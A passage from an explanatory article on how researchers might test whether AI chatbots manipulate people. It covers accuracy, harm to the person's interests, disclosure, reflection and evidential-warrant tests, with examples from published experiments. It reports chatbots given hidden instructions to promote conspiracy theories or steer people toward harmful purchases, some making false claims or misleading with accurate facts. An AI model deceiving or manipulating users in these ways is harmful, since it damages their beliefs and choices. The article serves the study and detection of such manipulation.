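| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
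| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the models could lie, they were not consistently more persuasive arguing for the truth than against it. No control group had an unrelated conversation, but in earlier experiments such groups barely changed their beliefs. Participants also didn't seem to notice when a chatbot was misleading them. When GPT-4o's safeguards were removed, participants rated its arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than its arguments against them, and rated it about equally unbiased in both roles. Very large changes, however, were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth. In the same experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

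A seventh version, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly did not follow the instruction to mislead. In 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it argued against the theory instead. Average belief in the theories fell by 14 points among everyone assigned to that condition.

Telling standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect in favour of the theories by almost two-thirds. This was partly because it stopped trying in about 15% of conversations, and often ended up arguing against the theory once it began listing facts. When it did try, it had 64% of the standard model's effect. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. Costello and colleagues use the term "paltering" for misleading people with accurate claims, as the savings sentence does. An accuracy test therefore has to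 check the conclusion people reach, because checking each sentence would miss paltering.

A chatbot can pass this test and still mislead people. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o moved people toward the truth when it argued against conspiracy theories, yet 11.8% of the claims it made in those arguments were false. Someone who gives up a false belief because of an invented statistic has still been tricked. Conversely, a chatbot that repeats an honest mistake fails the test, even though it hasn't manipulated anyone on accounts that require intent or carelessness. The test also doesn't help with questions that have no agreed answer, such as how much risk a saver should accept.

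### Do people choose worse options?

A researcher can test Barnhill's condition about the target's interests by giving people several options, one of them clearly best. Sabour and colleagues did this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Their 233 participants imagined either buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a probable scam, a product over budget, and a cheap product with costly subscription fees. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting, and self-blame.

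Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, exchanged at least ten turns with one of three versions of GPT-4o, and rated the options again. The neutral version was meant to help. The other two had a hidden instruction to promote one of the harmful options, and one of them also had a list of psychological strategies. The researchers treated each person's highest-rated option as their choice.

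| Change in choice | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: toward a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: toward the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: toward a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: toward the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different purchase figures, 35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim, but the gap is large either way. The list of strategies made almost no difference, which fits the weak link other studies found between tactics and outcomes.

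These results are good evidence that a chatbot with a harmful goal can lead people to worse choices, at least in imaginary scenarios. They are weaker evidence of how much harm it does compared with no advice, because the neutral chatbot helped people find the best option, and some of the gap comes from help that the other groups didn't get. The researchers also counted a switch from one harmful option to another as a move toward harm, even if the person was no worse off.

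*The Illusion of Choice*, a study of AI systems that look up documents before answering, reports a larger loss. The researchers planted misleading sources and instructed the system to reframe what it found. This reduced the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points in an artificial task with known right answers.

Researchers can define the best option in an invented scenario by specifying a budget and a list of needs. A real person's interests are harder to define. A risky fund may suit a saver with a secure pension but not one who will need the money next year, so researchers would have to know each saver's circumstances. They should also judge a choice by its prospects when the person made it. A careful saver who invested on accurate information just before a crash chose reasonably, even though she lost money.

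The test also misses manipulation that helps people. The friend who exaggerated the danger to stop a woman returning to an abusive partner would pass the test easily.

### Does the change survive disclosure?

If manipulation is hidden influence, revealing what was hidden should weaken it. Strawson's idea that some intentions can succeed even when they are known supports this prediction. A researcher could tell people the chatbot's aim or tactics after the conversation, ask them to rate the statement again, and see how much of the change in their ratings remains.

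She would need to make the same disclosure to a control group. Otherwise she couldn't tell whether people had dropped the chatbot's influence or were simply reacting to bad news about chatbots. The part that survives is:

**(average rating after conversation and disclosure) − (average rating after control conversation and disclosure)**

The control group would learn what another chatbot had been trying to do, since its own had no such aim.

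*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* comes close to this design. In its experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice without knowing that it had a harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money toward high-risk decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags on replies that applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and could open a reply to see the tactic and the hidden aim behind it. The other 250 had an ordinary chat window.

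Beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim in the ordinary window and 3.3 points with the disclosures. After allowing for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 16. People who saw the disclosures rated the chatbot's good intentions at 3.5 out of 7, while the others rated them at 5.0.

The paper describes this as 78% less belief shift, but the percentage depends on how ratings would have changed without any persuasion, which the study did not measure. If both groups' ratings would have risen by 2 points anyway, the disclosures removed about 90% of the chatbot's effect (12.0 of 13.3 points).

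The disclosures came during the conversation, so the result mainly shows that they prevented a change, not that they reversed one. At the end, all participants learned the hidden aim and rated the advice again, and both groups rated it lower than before. But the researchers didn't ask them to rate the belief again, which a disclosure test requires.

The experiment also didn't include an honest chatbot with the same warnings. Warning people that a chatbot could be manipulative might make them reject sound advice too. In the earlier experiment on debunking conspiracy theories, telling people that the chatbot would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. We would expect this contrast if honest, factual persuasion still works after disclosure and manipulation doesn't. But the warnings were very different, since one only mentioned persuasion and the other labelled individual replies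 as manipulative.

As a test, disclosure can be wrong in both directions. A saver who learns that the company earns a commission may throw out a sound survey along with the sales pitch. Conversely, the father who tells his child that he may not live much longer has nothing to disclose, and his appeal still works. The paper also cites research in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

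Running the test outside a laboratory is harder still, because someone has to know what to disclose. The DISARM interface got its labels from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When two people labelled replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. A chatbot that learned to manipulate during training may have no plan from which to take labels.

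### Does the person still agree after hearing the other side?

A reflection test is based on the idea that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. The researcher shows people the best case against their new view, gives them time to consider it, and asks them to rate the view again. People who reasoned well should usually be able to answer the objection or adjust their view, but those whose reasoning the chatbot got around may give up the new belief as soon as they think about it properly.

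The closest evidence comes from the corrections in the conspiracy experiments. After the chatbot had encouraged participants to believe a theory, they learned that it had probably given them false claims. They then talked to another copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the experiment with GPT-4o's safeguards removed, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. With standard GPT-4o, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below that level.

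In the experiment with newer models, Costello and colleagues also gave corrections to people who had heard arguments against their theory. The corrections reversed the effect of arguments for the theories but preserved the effect of arguments against them. This is the result we would expect from a reflection test if the misleading conversations were the manipulative ones.

The correction was one-sided, though. Its instructions were to rebut false claims, and conversations that argued against a theory may have contained fewer of them. It also combined a disclosure, a fact-check and a second persuasive conversation, so it is unclear which of them changed people's minds. Belief fell below its starting point, which suggests that the correction was itself persuasive.

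A control group that reads only the counterarguments would help show how much of the chatbot's effect remains. Suppose savers start at 40. One group talks to the chatbot and rises to 55, then falls to 38 after reading the counterarguments. If savers who read only the counterarguments fall to 30, the chatbot's effect is still 8 points, even though the first group ended below where it started. A fair test would also use equally strong counterarguments against honest and suspicious conversations.

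Willingness to repeat a view in public might be another sign that someone endorses it. Participants in the newer-model experiment wrote an imaginary social media post before and after their conversation. After arguments against a theory, the share who would probably post against it rose by 22 percentage points. Claude's arguments for a theory raised belief by 23 points, but the share who would post in its favour rose by only 9 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. People may have trusted the new belief less than their ratings suggest, and may also not have wanted to look foolish.

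The most troubling failure of a reflection test occurs when the manipulator has taught the target to dismiss contrary evidence. A chatbot that teaches a saver to distrust newspapers and regulators gives him a reason to dismiss their counterarguments. Iago does this to Othello, who takes Desdemona's denials as further proof of her guilt. Othello would firmly endorse his belief on reflection, so the test would not detect the manipulation.

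Testing for pressure requires a slightly different question. The patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting her doctor never believed it was the best option, so counterarguments about the drug won't reveal much. A researcher could ask her which option she thinks is best and compare her answer with what she did. A mismatch would suggest that something other than her own judgment determined her choice, although she may have sensibly valued good relations with her doctor.

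### Does the change exceed what the evidence supports?

A belief can also be mistaken because it is held too strongly. Trickery accounts can cover this mistake if the norms for beliefs include following the evidence. A warrant test compares how much a person's belief changed with how much the chatbot's evidence justified changing it.

Bayes' rule gives the justified change. Suppose a saver thinks there is a 0.40 probability that the fund will beat a savings account over ten years. The chatbot gives her a piece of evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Her new probability should be:

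**(0.40 × 2) ÷ (0.40 × 2 + 0.60 × 1) = 0.80 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 0.57**

If she now says 0.75, her estimate is 0.18 higher than the evidence warrants. Fear, the chatbot's confident tone or repetition might explain the excess. If the chatbot restates the same fact in new words and she counts it as a second, independent piece of evidence, she will reach 0.73 while believing that she has reasoned correctly.

The number 2 has to come from somewhere, and the result depends heavily on it.

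| How much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true | Justified probability | Excess if she says 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 times | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 times | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 3 times | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 4.5 times | 0.75 | None |

Researchers can calculate this ratio for a medical test or a draw from an urn, but for a paragraph about savers' regrets they would have to ask experts, and two experts could easily choose 1.5 and 3. The saver may also know something relevant that the researchers don't. The test therefore works best in experiments where the researchers construct the evidence. They would also need to ask participants for probabilities instead of agreement.

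Finishing at exactly 0.57 doesn't show that someone reasoned well. The hurried saver might ignore the evidence, panic, and reach the right number by chance.

The right ratio also depends on how the speaker selected the evidence. Suppose the company would tell every customer about savers who regretted waiting, whether the fund was good or bad. The sentence would be equally likely in both cases, so hearing it should leave the probability at 0.40. A saver who takes the sentence for an impartial report and raises the probability to 0.57 has calculated correctly from a false assumption about the speaker. Little (2023), a review of formal models of persuasion, considers only "fully rational" hearers, who update by Bayes' rule and understand the speaker's strategy. Few people who use a chatbot know its system prompt, so few can meet that standard.

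### A rational judge and a selective prosecutor

A speaker can steer even a hearer who knows the speaker's strategy. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. Without more evidence, the judge would acquit everyone, since each defendant is more likely to be innocent.

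The prosecutor decides what kind of investigation to run, such as which forensic tests to order, and has to report the result honestly. A perfect investigation would get him 30 convictions. He can do better with a cruder one:

1. It points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants.
2. It also points to guilt for 30 of the 70 innocent ones.
3. It points to innocence for the remaining 40.

The result points to guilt for 60 defendants, half of whom are guilty. For these defendants, the judge's probability of guilt rises from 0.30 to exactly 0.50, the lowest probability at which the model assumes she will convict. When the result points to innocence, her probability falls to zero. The prosecutor therefore gets 60 convictions, twice as many as he would if the judge knew who was guilty.

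The judge has made no error in reasoning. She knows what the prosecutor wants and how he designed the investigation, so disclosing these would tell her nothing new. Her belief follows Bayes' rule exactly, and further thought about the same evidence wouldn't change it. Her average belief is still 0.30, because it is 0.50 in 60 cases and zero in 40. She decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, as many as if she had acquitted everyone. She is worse off only compared with a full investigation, which would have let her decide all 100 correctly.

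Passing the warrant test therefore shows that the hearer handled the evidence properly, but it doesn't clear the speaker, who may have chosen that evidence to get a result. Under hidden-influence accounts, the prosecutor would not be manipulating the judge, because she knows everything. Under Klenk's account, he might be, if he cares about convictions and not about whether his investigation reveals good reasons to convict. The 30 innocent people in prison have a serious complaint whether or not this counts as manipulation.

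A savings company could do something similar by choosing which surveys to commission and then reporting every result truthfully. Language models may be able to learn such strategies. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small Llama model to reveal information in ways that moved another model's stance, and its results improved considerably. A review of transcripts by 45 people found that the listening model generally changed its stance in reasonable ways, but nobody tested whether the trained model could steer people.

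### A profile instead of a verdict

Since each test misses some cases, it makes sense to report the results side by side. The profile proposed here is this reference's own synthesis, not an established method. It describes one model in one population and setting, because changing any of these can change the results:

- **Model.** Asked to promote conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, while GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14.
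- **Population.** Costello and colleagues estimated the gap between the effects of arguing for and against a theory. It was about 18 points in the least easily moved quarter of participants and 39 in the most easily moved. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction.
- **Setting.** The gap was also about twice as large for theories that 9/11 was an inside job as for theories about Area 51. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion on economic policy moved views much less than one open conversation did. Google DeepMind likewise notes that manipulation is hard to test because its effects vary with topic, culture and context.

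Researchers should run the same tests on a chatbot built to be honest, in the same population. Without that comparison, they can't tell whether people gave up a belief after disclosure because the chatbot had manipulated them or because they distrust any chatbot after a warning. The profile should also list how often the chatbot used manipulative tactics, since none of the five tests detects an attempt that had no effect.

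Combining the results into one score would hide the disagreement between accounts of manipulation. A company that thinks manipulation must be hidden will care most about disclosure, and a regulator concerned with harm will care most about interests. With separate results, they can use the same profile and disagree openly about which row matters. Running several tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of five independent tests has a 5% chance of one, an honest chatbot has about a 23% chance of failing at least one test (1 − 0.95⁵).

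### A profile of the savings chatbot

Suppose the company uses the frightening version of the savings sentence, which is true but leaves out the savers who regretted moving their money. Researchers test it on customers who are within ten years of retirement and deciding what to do with real savings. An honest version of the chatbot also tells customers about those regrets.

Customers state the probability that waiting leads to regret more often than moving does, a claim that is false according to the company's records. The figures are all invented and show differences from a control group. Customers in every group start with a stated probability of 0.40.

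| Test | What researchers measure | Frightening version | Honest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Change in the probability given to the false claim | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Interests | Share who invest money they need within a year | +5 percentage points | No difference |
| Disclosure | Change that remains after learning how the company chose the answer | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| Reflection | Change that remains after reading counterarguments | +0.04 | −0.20 |
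| Warrant | Change beyond what the evidence supports | 0.25 | None |

The frightening version does badly on every test. The warrant result assumes the company would have used the sentence however good the fund was, so the sentence alone justified no change. Given results like these, someone could reasonably conclude that, on most accounts philosophers have proposed, the chatbot manipulates customers of this kind.

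A real profile would probably be more mixed. Suppose a sound survey had found that most savers who waited regretted it, and the chatbot reported this accurately but hid the company's commission. Customers' beliefs would become more accurate and might not go beyond what the survey justified. But some of the change might disappear when customers learned about the commission. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could point to the hidden motive, while a defender of the company could reply that the customers had good evidence and were wrong to discard it.

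The profile describes groups, so it can't show what happened to the hurried saver. A researcher could tell him that just as many people regretted moving their money and ask whether he would still have invested. If he says no, that is some evidence that the omission made the difference, though he may be judging with hindsight. The careful saver would probably stay at 55, because she based her rating on figures she looked up herself.
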